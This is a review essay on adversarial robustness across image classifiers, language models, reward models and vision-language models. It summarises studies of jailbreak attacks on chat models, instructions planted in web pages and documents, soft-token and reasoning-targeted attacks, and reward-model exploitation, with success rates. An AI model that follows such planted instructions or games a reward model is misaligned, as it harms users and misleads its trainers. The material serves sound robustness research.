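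Evaluation is even harder for purification, in which a generative model cleans each picture before it reaches the classifier. OODRobustBench leaves out most defences of this type because they use randomness or an internal search, which can stop a standard attack but leave the model open to an adaptive one. The best version in *AMRM-Pure* (2026), tuned only on $L_\infty$ attacks, scored 65.1% against $L_1$ attacks and 73.6% against $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10.

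### Adversarial training at web scale

The scale view suggests keeping the narrow attack and broadening the training data instead. In Li and colleagues' comparisons, extra training data improved robustness to both new data and new attacks, even after accounting for greater robustness to the training attack. Larger models were also more robust to both, but they were much less robust to new attacks than their robustness to the training attack predicted.

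Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, adversarially trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images. To reduce the compute needed, they did most of the training on smaller images with a two-step attack, then fine-tuned briefly on larger images with a three-step attack. A CLIP-style text encoder turned the captions into targets, so the images didn't need class labels. Training still took about 12 times as much compute as training the previous best model.

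They trained only against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255. The table shows the percent accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack for their network and an earlier one, ConvNeXt-L.

| Model | No attack | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ (held out) | $L_1$ (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, 224-pixel pictures | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L, 320-pixel pictures | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| Web-scale transformer | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

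The two ConvNeXt-L rows are the same network tested at different resolutions. The larger pictures have twice as many pixels but the same $L_2$ and $L_1$ limits, so the attacker can change each pixel less, which probably explains much of the improvement. The web-scale model's last training stage used 336-pixel pictures, so comparing it with the 320-pixel row is fairer. Its gains over that row are 11.6 points on the training attack, 14.2 on $L_2$ and 12.9 on $L_1$.

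The variety of training data seems to matter as well as the amount of training. When Wang and colleagues replaced ImageNet's 1.3 million images with a dataset ten times as large, but kept the total number of examples processed during training the same, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 54.7% to 56.1%. Using a bigger network added only 0.2 points on the smaller dataset but 2.2 points on the larger one.

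This is the best evidence that scale widens trained robustness, and the gain required both scale and adversarial training. The Instagram networks, which had a billion extra pictures but no adversarial training, did little better than an ordinary ResNet-50 under gradient-based attacks. But both held-out attacks here are $L_p$ attacks, to which $L_\infty$ robustness already carries over fairly well. Wang and colleagues didn't report results for spatial distortions, recolouring or attacks on shifted photographs, where the earlier models did worst.

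Architecture has a smaller effect, which depends on the test. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the layer that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutional layers and changed the training recipe. They found that these changes together helped more against unseen $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks than against the $L_\infty$ attack used in training. But on OODRobustBench's broader set of held-out attacks, their ConvNeXt-B with the new layers beat the version without them by only 1.8 points, compared with 3.8 on the training attack.

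When training images are scarce, the choice of pretrained network also matters. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 1,440 ways of adversarially fine-tuning pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters. All were trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, then tested on those as well as $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks and common corruptions. Convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best. Adversarially pretrained networks were the better choice only when there was little compute for fine-tuning. Convolutional networks may lose their advantage at larger scale. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a ConvNeXt beat a transformer by 1.7 points after adversarial training on ImageNet alone, but when both networks were larger and 400 million web images were added, the transformer won by 3.7 points.

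## Does size make language models robust, with and without robustness training?

In the image experiments, scale improved robustness most when engineers also trained the networks against attacks. Language models allow a wider test of the same question, because developers often release one model in several sizes with similar training, and the largest can have several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

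### Misspellings, negation and unusual tokens

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, made small changes to test questions, such as misspelling a word, rewriting a sentence in Singaporean English or adding a negation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the changed versions. People then checked that each question still had a clear answer and noted whether the right answer had changed. The effect of a change on a model is

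$$U=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert m_i-o_i\rvert$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if the model gets original question $i$ right and 0 if not, and $m_i$ is the same for the changed version. $U$ is therefore the percentage of questions on which the change turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The table gives $U$ for three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on school maths problems.

| Change | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
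|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Capital letters | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Active to passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Singaporean English | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of 13 changes | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters helped a lot with misspellings and much less with negation, and going to 405 billion brought no further gain on average. Each figure for a single change comes from about 100 problems, so differences of a few points may be chance, including the drop from 22 to 17 for negation and most of the differences between the two larger models.

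Negation is probably hard for a different reason. Misspelling a word in a problem doesn't change the answer, but negating a premise can, as when Ann does not give away three apples. Otmakhova and colleagues interpret the failures as memorization, with models ignoring the changed premise. A larger model can memorize more, so extra size may not help much with negation.

The score also mixes robustness with ability. If a small model gets a problem right only some of the time, its answer can flip even when the change is harmless. Some of the gain from 8 to 70 billion parameters may therefore come from better arithmetic, and $U$, unlike effective robustness, does not correct for that.

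On other tasks, size mattered surprisingly little. When models had to pick out names of people, places and other things, the largest Llama had an average $U$ of 6.4. BERT, a 2018 model with less than a thousandth as many parameters, had 7.4 after being fine-tuned for the task, and DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, had 13.0.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, found a clearer advantage for large models on text from unfamiliar sources. Smaller models fine-tuned on enough data did better on text like their training data, but large models given only worked examples in the prompt (in-context learning) did better on the unfamiliar text. CLIP showed a similar trade-off after adaptation to ImageNet. In Yuan and Chen's study, five established robustness methods gave no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

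Some disturbances change a language model's input without changing the text a person sees. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but other valid splits exist. For example, "robustness" could become "robust" and "ness", or "rob", "ust" and "ness". In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) gave models randomly chosen splits of test questions in 27 languages.

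Larger models lost somewhat less accuracy. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the random splits cut accuracy on reading questions by 14.6%, 12.0% and 10.8% of its usual value, and on maths problems by 21.1%, 19.9% and 16.2%. But two models of the same size could differ by more than these three did. Averaged over six tests, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters lost 23.8% and Qwen3 with 8 billion lost 11.4%. The losses largely persisted when the unusual split had almost the same number of tokens as the standard one, so longer inputs can't be the main cause.

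Models were generally more stable in English than in languages whose words the tokenizer normally breaks into many pieces. The stability in English is incidental robustness, since training almost always uses standard splits. It is hard to explain under the coverage view, unless misspellings and rare words in web text expose models to similar fragments.

Training on unusual splits added little to accuracy on random splits. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned a model on English science questions, with 30 copies of each question split in varied ways, and tested it in all the languages. Accuracy on random splits rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning on 30 copies with the standard split raised it to 73.7%, so by the counterfactual test, variety accounted for only 1.1 points of the 3-point gain. Accuracy on standard splits also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, and the relative loss from random splits stayed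 at about 8.6%.

### Attacks on models of different sizes

Unlike those changes, the attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) were meant to make a particular model fail. Recruited participants tried to draw harmful replies from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They attacked four kinds of model at each size: a plain language model, the same model with a prompt asking for helpful and harmless replies, a system that generated several replies and kept the least harmful, and a model trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Only the models trained on human feedback were harder to attack at larger sizes.

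Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that three sizes are too few to establish a clear trend. They ran automated attacks on ten models from Pythia, a family built for research, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

They fine-tuned these models on six classification tasks, without any training against attacks. The tasks were detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, choosing the more harmless of two chatbot conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and identifying the longer of two words. A seventh task, used only for Qwen2.5 chat models, was refusing harmful requests.

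Each attack added a short string of tokens to the input. One chose the tokens at random, one used the model's gradients to choose them, and one searched for effective tokens without gradients. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model had handled the original input correctly, so ordinary mistakes wouldn't count as a lack of robustness.

The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. General ability can't explain much of that result, because even the smallest model detected spam with 98% accuracy without an attack. On word length, size made no visible difference.

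Size mattered less in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. One reason is the narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining dataset, much of it written by larger models, also reduced the differences.

Refusing harmful requests was the only task on which robustness rose steadily with size. The chat models had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it. Their explanation fits Ganguli and colleagues' result, but Howe and colleagues did not test any chat models without safety training for comparison.

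Attackers got more predictable returns from scale than defenders did. If $q$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ is the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

$$\log_{10}\frac{q}{1-q}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each model, task and attack. Doubling the compute multiplies the odds of success by $2^a$. If $a$ is 1, for example, doubling raises a success rate of 1% to about 2%, and one of 50% to 67%. With compute measured as a share of what it cost to pretrain the model, $a$ was usually smaller for larger models, so extra compute helped the attacker less. There were exceptions, including the search without gradients on spam, where $a$ was larger for larger Pythia models.

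### Adding adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean text. They strengthened the attack each round so that the models kept making mistakes. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

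Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more compute, because the compute used per example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would have to learn from less than a tenth of the examples to use less compute overall, and the larger models did not reduce the number of examples that much. They also kept any lead they had at the start but did not widen it.

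This differs somewhat from Kurakin and colleagues' result for image classifiers, in which robustness rose consistently with width only after adversarial training. In the language experiments, adversarial training worked at every size, and size mainly changed how many examples it took. For Pythia models classifying spam, adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute cut the success rate of one gradient attack from 50% to under 10%.

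### Which new attacks the training covered

Training against the gradient attack also protected models of every size against the same attack with twice as many steps, and against the weaker attack, which searches without gradients. Protection transferred to the weaker attack no better in larger models than in smaller ones, since each model's protection against it was proportional to its robustness against the gradient attack.

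Training on random strings helped much less against the gradient attack. It lowered the attack's success rate from over 95% to under 75% for small models, and larger models gained even less. Howe and colleagues suggest that a small model can improve just by being trained on odd strings, while a larger model already handles those and needs harder examples.

They also tested the models with the attack string moved from the end of the text, where it always appeared in training. When they inserted it 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on spam, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust, even though the attack used the same gradient search as in training. They ran this last test only once per model because it took a lot of compute, so small differences between model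 sizes mean little in it.

This fits the coverage view well. The models may have learned to discount strange text near the end of an input rather than strange text in general, and larger models generalized a little further. How far a model generalizes also depends on the task. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters handled the slightly moved string on the spam task but not on the harder harmlessness task.

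### When attacker and defender both spend more

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. If $A$ is the attacker's compute and $D$ is the defender's, a straight line on logarithmic axes means

$$A=k\,D^{s}$$

where $s$ is the slope of the line. For every model size they studied, $s$ was below 1.

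If $s$ is 0.5 and the defender doubles $D$, the compute the attacker needs rises by a factor of only $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41. An attacker who also doubles their compute then has about 1.41 times as much as they need, so their success rate rises above 2%. To double the compute the attacker needs, the defender has to quadruple $D$. If the slope $s$ were 1, doubling compute on both sides would leave the success rate unchanged.

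Larger models had a higher $k$, which means that after the same amount of adversarial training, attacking them took more compute. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. This conclusion extrapolates far beyond the classifiers they tested, which had at most 12 billion parameters. It also leaves out the compute needed to pretrain and run the larger model, and the balance was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

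The defender's and attacker's compute are also not directly comparable, because the defender trains the model once while the attacker uses $A$ again for every input. Someone who needs thousands of spam messages to get through therefore needs much more compute than someone who needs a single harmful answer, even at the same slope.

### Expensive and cheap attacks on chat models

An attacker can also choose a method that takes less compute. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (*Risk Under Pressure*, 2026) attacked chat models with 200 harmful requests, allowing up to ten steps per request. One attack used gradients, another had a language model rewrite the request after each failure, and a third put the request into ready-made templates. A separate language model judged whether each attack had worked. The table gives the success rates in percent.

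| Model | Gradient | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73 | 97 | 94 |
| Tulu 3, before chat training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tulu 3, after imitating good replies | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| Tulu 3, after training on checkable tasks | 54 | 79 | 90 |
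| Qwen3, 4 billion | 36 | 98 | 86 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 67 | 75 | 83 |

As model size rose from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the gradient attack's success rate fell by 26 points, the template attack's by 5 and the rewriting attack's by only 2. The gradient attack needed about 20 times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate against the larger model. Most of this increase comes from the compute needed to run the larger model rather than from greater resistance to the attack. Each step of the attack tries 128 candidate strings on the target, so a step takes about 14 times as much compute on a model 14 times as large. The template attack needed only 2.8 times as much compute against the larger model.

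An attacker can avoid some of the extra compute by preparing the attack on a small model. Strings made with the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, but the rate soon stopped rising with more compute.

Training made more difference than size in these tests. The four versions of Tulu 3, an openly documented model, all have 8 billion parameters. In the first stage of chat training, the model learned to imitate good replies, and the success rate of templates fell from 100% to 50%. It rose to 90% after two more stages, in which the model learned first from pairs of better and worse replies and then from rewards on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths.

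Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks, and that rewards for correct answers may have made careful refusals less of a priority. The experiment doesn't test these explanations, but it shows that later training for other purposes can undo much of a model's robustness without changing its size.

Extra safety training had mixed effects on Qwen3. Attack success rates fell from 98% to 75% for rewriting and from 86% to 83% for templates, but rose from 36% to 67% for the gradient attack. The safety training used attacks in natural language, whereas the gradient attack produces strings that look like nonsense. This mismatch can explain why the training didn't help against the gradient attack, but not why it made the model so much more vulnerable to it.

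The benefit also varied with the subject of the request. Reaching a 50% success rate with templates took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the likely cause is uneven safety data, since safety datasets often contain over three times as many examples of some harms as of others.

Ten steps is few for a gradient attack, so an attacker could succeed more than 73% of the time against the largest Qwen2.5 model. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, attack success kept rising with compute. The results for the low-compute attacks are harder to dismiss, because those attacks nearly always succeeded against every Qwen2.5 size within the same ten steps.

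### The claim that bigger is safer

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue that robustness grows with capacity when a model learns from examples in its prompt. Their theory covers a very simple model with a single layer of linear attention. Each prompt contains $N$ examples of a linear relationship between $d$ input numbers and an output, and the model must predict the output for a new input. An attacker may shift the distribution of these relationships by a distance $r$. The worst-case loss then satisfies

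$$L_{\text{worst}}\le L_0+C_1\,r\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{r^2}{\sqrt N}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right)$$

where $L_0$ is the loss without a shift, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $m$ is the width of an attention head, which the theory uses as its measure of capacity. When the first penalty dominates, a head four times as wide tolerates a shift twice as large for the same extra loss.

The dependence on $m$ comes from an assumption that sensitivity falls as heads get wider, which introduces the factor $\sqrt{d/m}$. This assumption is separate from the rest of the theory, which starts from earlier results that a model of this kind, when optimally trained, makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical method. The theory derives a limit on the sensitivity of those predictions, and that limit doesn't contain $m$. The theorem therefore shows what follows if capacity makes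 a model less sensitive, but doesn't establish that it does.

The second penalty doesn't shrink as $m$ grows either, so capacity alone can't raise the guaranteed tolerance without limit. Suppose both constants are 1, $d = N = 16$, the acceptable extra loss is 1, and the last term is negligible. The tolerated shift is then 0.83 for $m=16$ and 1.24 for $m=64$, and it never exceeds 2, however wide the heads are.

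Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters. They gave some of the examples in the prompt wrong labels and recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which a model's accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this share rose with size in Qwen2.5 chat models, from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, however, the 7-billion model scored 0.57, slightly below the 3-billion model's 0.60. The 3-billion model has more layers, which Zhang and colleagues count as extra capacity, but in another family a model with 24 layers scored only 0.20, while one with 12 layers scored 0.30.

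A high score here may not reflect better learning from examples. On a task with two possible labels, mostly wrong examples support the opposite of the correct rule, so a model that still answers correctly must be relying on what it knew before. This can be useful, but the robustness comes from ignoring the examples in the prompt. It is also unclear how scores above 0.5 arose, since the described tests changed at most half of the labels.

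Zhang and colleagues call the ability to learn from examples a prerequisite for robustness, because models with less than 70% accuracy on correctly labelled examples scored near zero on their robustness measure. But the measure more or less guarantees this, since a model that starts below 70% can't stay above 70% after labels are changed. For the same reason, the 0.90 correlation between ordinary accuracy and robustness is partly a result of how robustness was measured.

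The positive trend among the smaller Qwen2.5 models is still evidence that capacity helps somewhat. But it concerns wrong labels in the prompt, and smaller models can be more robust to other prompt attacks. Howe and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks that filled a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour often worked better on larger models.

### Reward models

Larger reward models can also be more vulnerable. Reward models score a chat model's replies during its training. The chat model learns to produce replies that score highly, so it can learn to exploit any weakness in the scoring. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong family of reward models with no known adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

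| Attack | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits to letters and words | 86.0 | 57.3 | 84.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 86.3 | 68.3 | 88.0 |
| Plausible word swaps | 95.0 | 89.7 | 93.7 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.46 | 0.56 | 2.01 |

In the first three attacks, a program edited a bad reply until it outscored a good one. The model with 3 billion parameters resisted these best, and the largest was about as vulnerable as the smallest. In the fourth, the attacker inserted an unrelated sentence into a good reply and succeeded if the score went up. This attack succeeded about four times as often against the largest model as against the smallest, though still rarely. There was only one model at each size, so the differences could come from details of training rather than size.

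Robustness training had a much larger effect on inserted sentences. Tamber and colleagues trained their own reward model with 3 billion parameters and found that inserted sentences succeeded 2.33% of the time without any robustness training. Training that penalized higher scores for replies with inserted sentences cut this to 0.03%. Training against gradient-guided swaps lowered it only to 2.04%. That training did cut the success of the swaps themselves from 95.3% to 68.3%, and of random edits from 93.3% to 73.7%.

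They also combined four kinds of robustness training in one model. Random edits then succeeded 62.7% of the time, gradient-guided swaps 64.7% and inserted sentences 0.03%. Plausible word swaps, which weren't part of the training, still succeeded 97.0% of the time, but they took an average of 83 steps instead of 49.

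## Does longer reasoning make a model robust by itself?

Developers fix a model's size and training before release, but they can change how long it reasons each time someone uses it. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Developers mainly want this for harder problems in maths and programming. If longer reasoning also protects against an attack that wasn't used in training, the protection is incidental.

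Longer reasoning alone could plausibly make a model more robust. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger. A model that answers at once may obey the instruction, while one that reasons first can compare it with the user's request and reject it.

### Text attacks on o1

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning by itself makes a model robust, using two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied only how much the models reasoned, with no adversarial training for the tasks and, in the text experiments, no special defensive prompt.

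Many of the tests used maths problems. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags, and the attacker could write anything there. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the space with worked examples that ended in the wrong answer. For any fixed number of examples, this attack's success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

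One transcript shows how reasoning can help. After 22 examples that ended in 42, the prompt asked for 66 × 53. In its reasoning, the model considered 42, noted that the examples were inside the section to ignore, and arrived at the correct answer, 3,498. But a little reasoning can also help the attacker. When the attacker's goal was to get seven times the correct answer, attacks at first succeeded more often as reasoning increased, probably because the model needed some reasoning to do the extra multiplication.

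Human attackers also had more trouble when the model reasoned longer. Forty testers tried to get forbidden content out of o1-preview at five reasoning levels, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Each average rests on only 20 successful prompts, but the lowest level was the weakest on both measures.

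Longer reasoning helped little when an attacking model could reword harmful requests freely. The attacker found a version that worked within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues blame vague rules and grading more than a lack of robustness. In a related test, for example, the grader counted a general account of how people plagiarized in the past as help with plagiarism. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the clearest gains come from artificial tasks with one correct answer.

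Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. A prompt designed to make the model think less worked well on o1-mini but less well on o1-preview. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, although a more confusing attack might cause both the long reasoning and the failure.

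The strongest text attack used soft tokens, which are vectors of numbers that the attacker feeds into the model in place of words and tunes using the model's gradients. With enough soft tokens and no limit on their size, the attack almost always succeeded. When their size was limited, longer reasoning helped on nearly all tasks, but attacks with enough soft tokens still worked well. Outsiders can't normally make this white-box attack on o1 because they don't have access to its gradients.

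So o1 resisted attacks it hadn't trained on, but other training may have been necessary. Zaremba and colleagues list several abilities they assume the model already has, including telling instructions from data and knowing the safety rules. For harmful requests, they relied on what o1 had learned about the rules in safety training. They didn't test a reasoning model without that training, so their results can't show how robust reasoning alone would make a model.

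### Attackers who can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They set the reasoning length directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they cut it off and asked for the final answer. If it tried to stop early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

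The gain appeared in these smaller models too. In one test, documents contained unrelated instructions that the model was supposed to ignore. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of them when its reasoning was short and about 75% when it was long. Longer reasoning also raised how often it kept a secret password from attackers, from about 60% of the time to 80%. Wu and colleagues attribute both gains mainly to their prompts, which told the models explicitly what to ignore and what to protect. Longer reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests, where they gave no such guidance. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of these requests at every reasoning length.

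These results assume that the attacker sees only the final answer. Wu and colleagues also scored the reasoning text, counting a failure if the forbidden material appeared anywhere in it. On this measure, the models scored much worse when they reasoned for longer. R1-Qwen-14B's score on planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%.

Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance for a leak. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it, then

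$$\Pr(\text{leak within } L \text{ tokens}) \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

With a $p$ of 0.0001, the bound is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The risk in a real model surely varies from token to token, but that hardly affects the direction of the result. A longer text contains at least as many leaks as its own beginning, so this way of scoring almost guarantees a decline.

How much the decline matters depends on what the attacker wants. If the secret is a password, a single mention in visible reasoning leaks it. But if the attacker wants the model to act on a planted instruction, mentioning the instruction in the reasoning does no harm as long as the final answer doesn't follow it. In that case, the fall from 90% to below 20% is less alarming than it looks.

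Hiding the reasoning only partly removes the problem. Some models can use tools while they reason, so an attack can cause damage before the model gives a final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools in their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided every unsafe call with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% of them with 8,000. Attackers can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning, as participants in a public competition did with both o1 models.

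### Claude with thinking on and off

Anthropic has tested some of its Claude models against planted instructions, with reasoning (which it calls thinking) switched on and off. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded without the company's additional filters for planted instructions. The figures for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, and those for the older Opus 4.8 from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July.

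| Model | Test | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Coding | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Sonnet 5 | Coding, stronger attacker | 19.47 | 40.30 |
| Sonnet 5 | Computer use | 2.25 | 4.86 |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 2.68 | 3.61 |
| Opus 5 | Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93 | 84.94 |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 0.18 | 3.57 |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03 | 17.44 |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 7.14 | 6.21 |

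The attacker was an automated tool tuned on the same scenarios it was tested on, and it made 200 attempts at each. Thinking lowered its success rate in five of the eight comparisons, sometimes by a lot, and raised it in three. Sonnet 5 gives the cleanest coding comparison, because a safety filter sent many of Opus 5's coding requests to Opus 4.8. Thinking halved the stronger attacker's success rate on Sonnet 5, but at least one attempt still worked in 36 of the 40 scenarios. This gain is useful, but the success rate was still far above the near-zero rates for attacks on o1 in maths problems.

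Comparisons between runs with and without thinking are easy to get wrong. In earlier runs of the Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking", a default setting had left thinking on. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 in computer use succeeded 0.39% of the time without thinking, slightly less often than with it. The corrected figure in September was 3.57%.

### Images that a model misreads

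Longer reasoning helped o1 much less with attacked images. Zaremba and colleagues used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs whose pixels had been changed by up to 16/255 to fool other models. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) put the attack's success rate against o1 at 46% originally and 39% at the highest reasoning level shown. Reasoning also improved o1's accuracy on the unaltered photographs, so some of this small gain may not be robustness. Zaremba and colleagues used special defensive prompting only in the image tests.

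McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't help if the model has already misread the image. They had three vision-language models describe an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name the subject from each description. A model without adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" however long it reasoned. A model with heavy adversarial training described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird when it reasoned briefly but correctly chose the coot when it reasoned longer.

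The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis generalizes this and applies the coverage view to reasoning. It predicts that extra compute at inference improves robustness more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. For example, a model that has learned to read attacked images, and separately to follow instructions, may then be able to follow an instruction about an attacked image.

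They tested the hypothesis on three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA had light adversarial training, applied only to its image encoder, with image changes of up to 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA was trained adversarially with changes of up to 8/255, both while pretraining on web images and while learning to follow instructions about images. On four standard benchmarks under attack, the three models averaged 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5, respectively.

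In the main experiment, a white-box attacker tried to make the model give a wrong one-word answer about an object's shape, colour or texture, for example "cube" for a soccer ball. The attacker could change pixels by up to 64/255, a very large change. As a defence, the prompt told the model to trust the text over the image if they conflicted, then repeated a true sentence such as "A round soccer ball sits in the grass." These models don't reason at length, so the extra compute came from repeating this sentence. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed.

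| Model | Adversarial training | No defence | Sentence once | 3 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

The defence multiplied the number of steps by about 2.5 in the heavily trained model and by 1.2 in the untrained one. But adding the instruction and the sentence once produced about two thirds of the gain in the heavily trained model. The rise from 50.8 to 63.2 steps with further repetition is not much larger than the margin of error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that adversarial training makes a defensive instruction work than that more compute does. The defence also only slows the attack, from 25 steps to 63, which may not deter the attacker.

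The content of the added text mattered: in a smaller test, the heavily trained model's gain was smaller and more erratic when random tokens replaced the true sentence. The size of the attack also mattered. When changes were limited to 16/255, the defence raised the number of steps for the lightly trained model from 18.8 to 27.2, a much larger gain than at 64/255. McDonald and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, because smaller changes leave an image closer to the training data. But smaller changes also weaken the attack, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

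In another experiment, the attacker tried to make each model repeat an insult written on a photograph. An instruction to ignore the writing made the insult much less likely in the heavily trained model, had almost no effect in the lightly trained one, and seemed to make the untrained one more vulnerable. The instruction helped the heavily trained model only when the researchers had started its reply with a correct description of the photograph.

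### Reasoning about attacked photographs

McDonald and colleagues then returned to Attack-Bard and let the models write up to 500 tokens of description and reasoning before answering. They also tested two much larger models that had no adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
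| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |

On attacked photographs, only the two adversarially trained models gained significantly from reasoning. Larger size didn't make up for a lack of adversarial training, but the larger models chose among 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their scores aren't comparable with the others.

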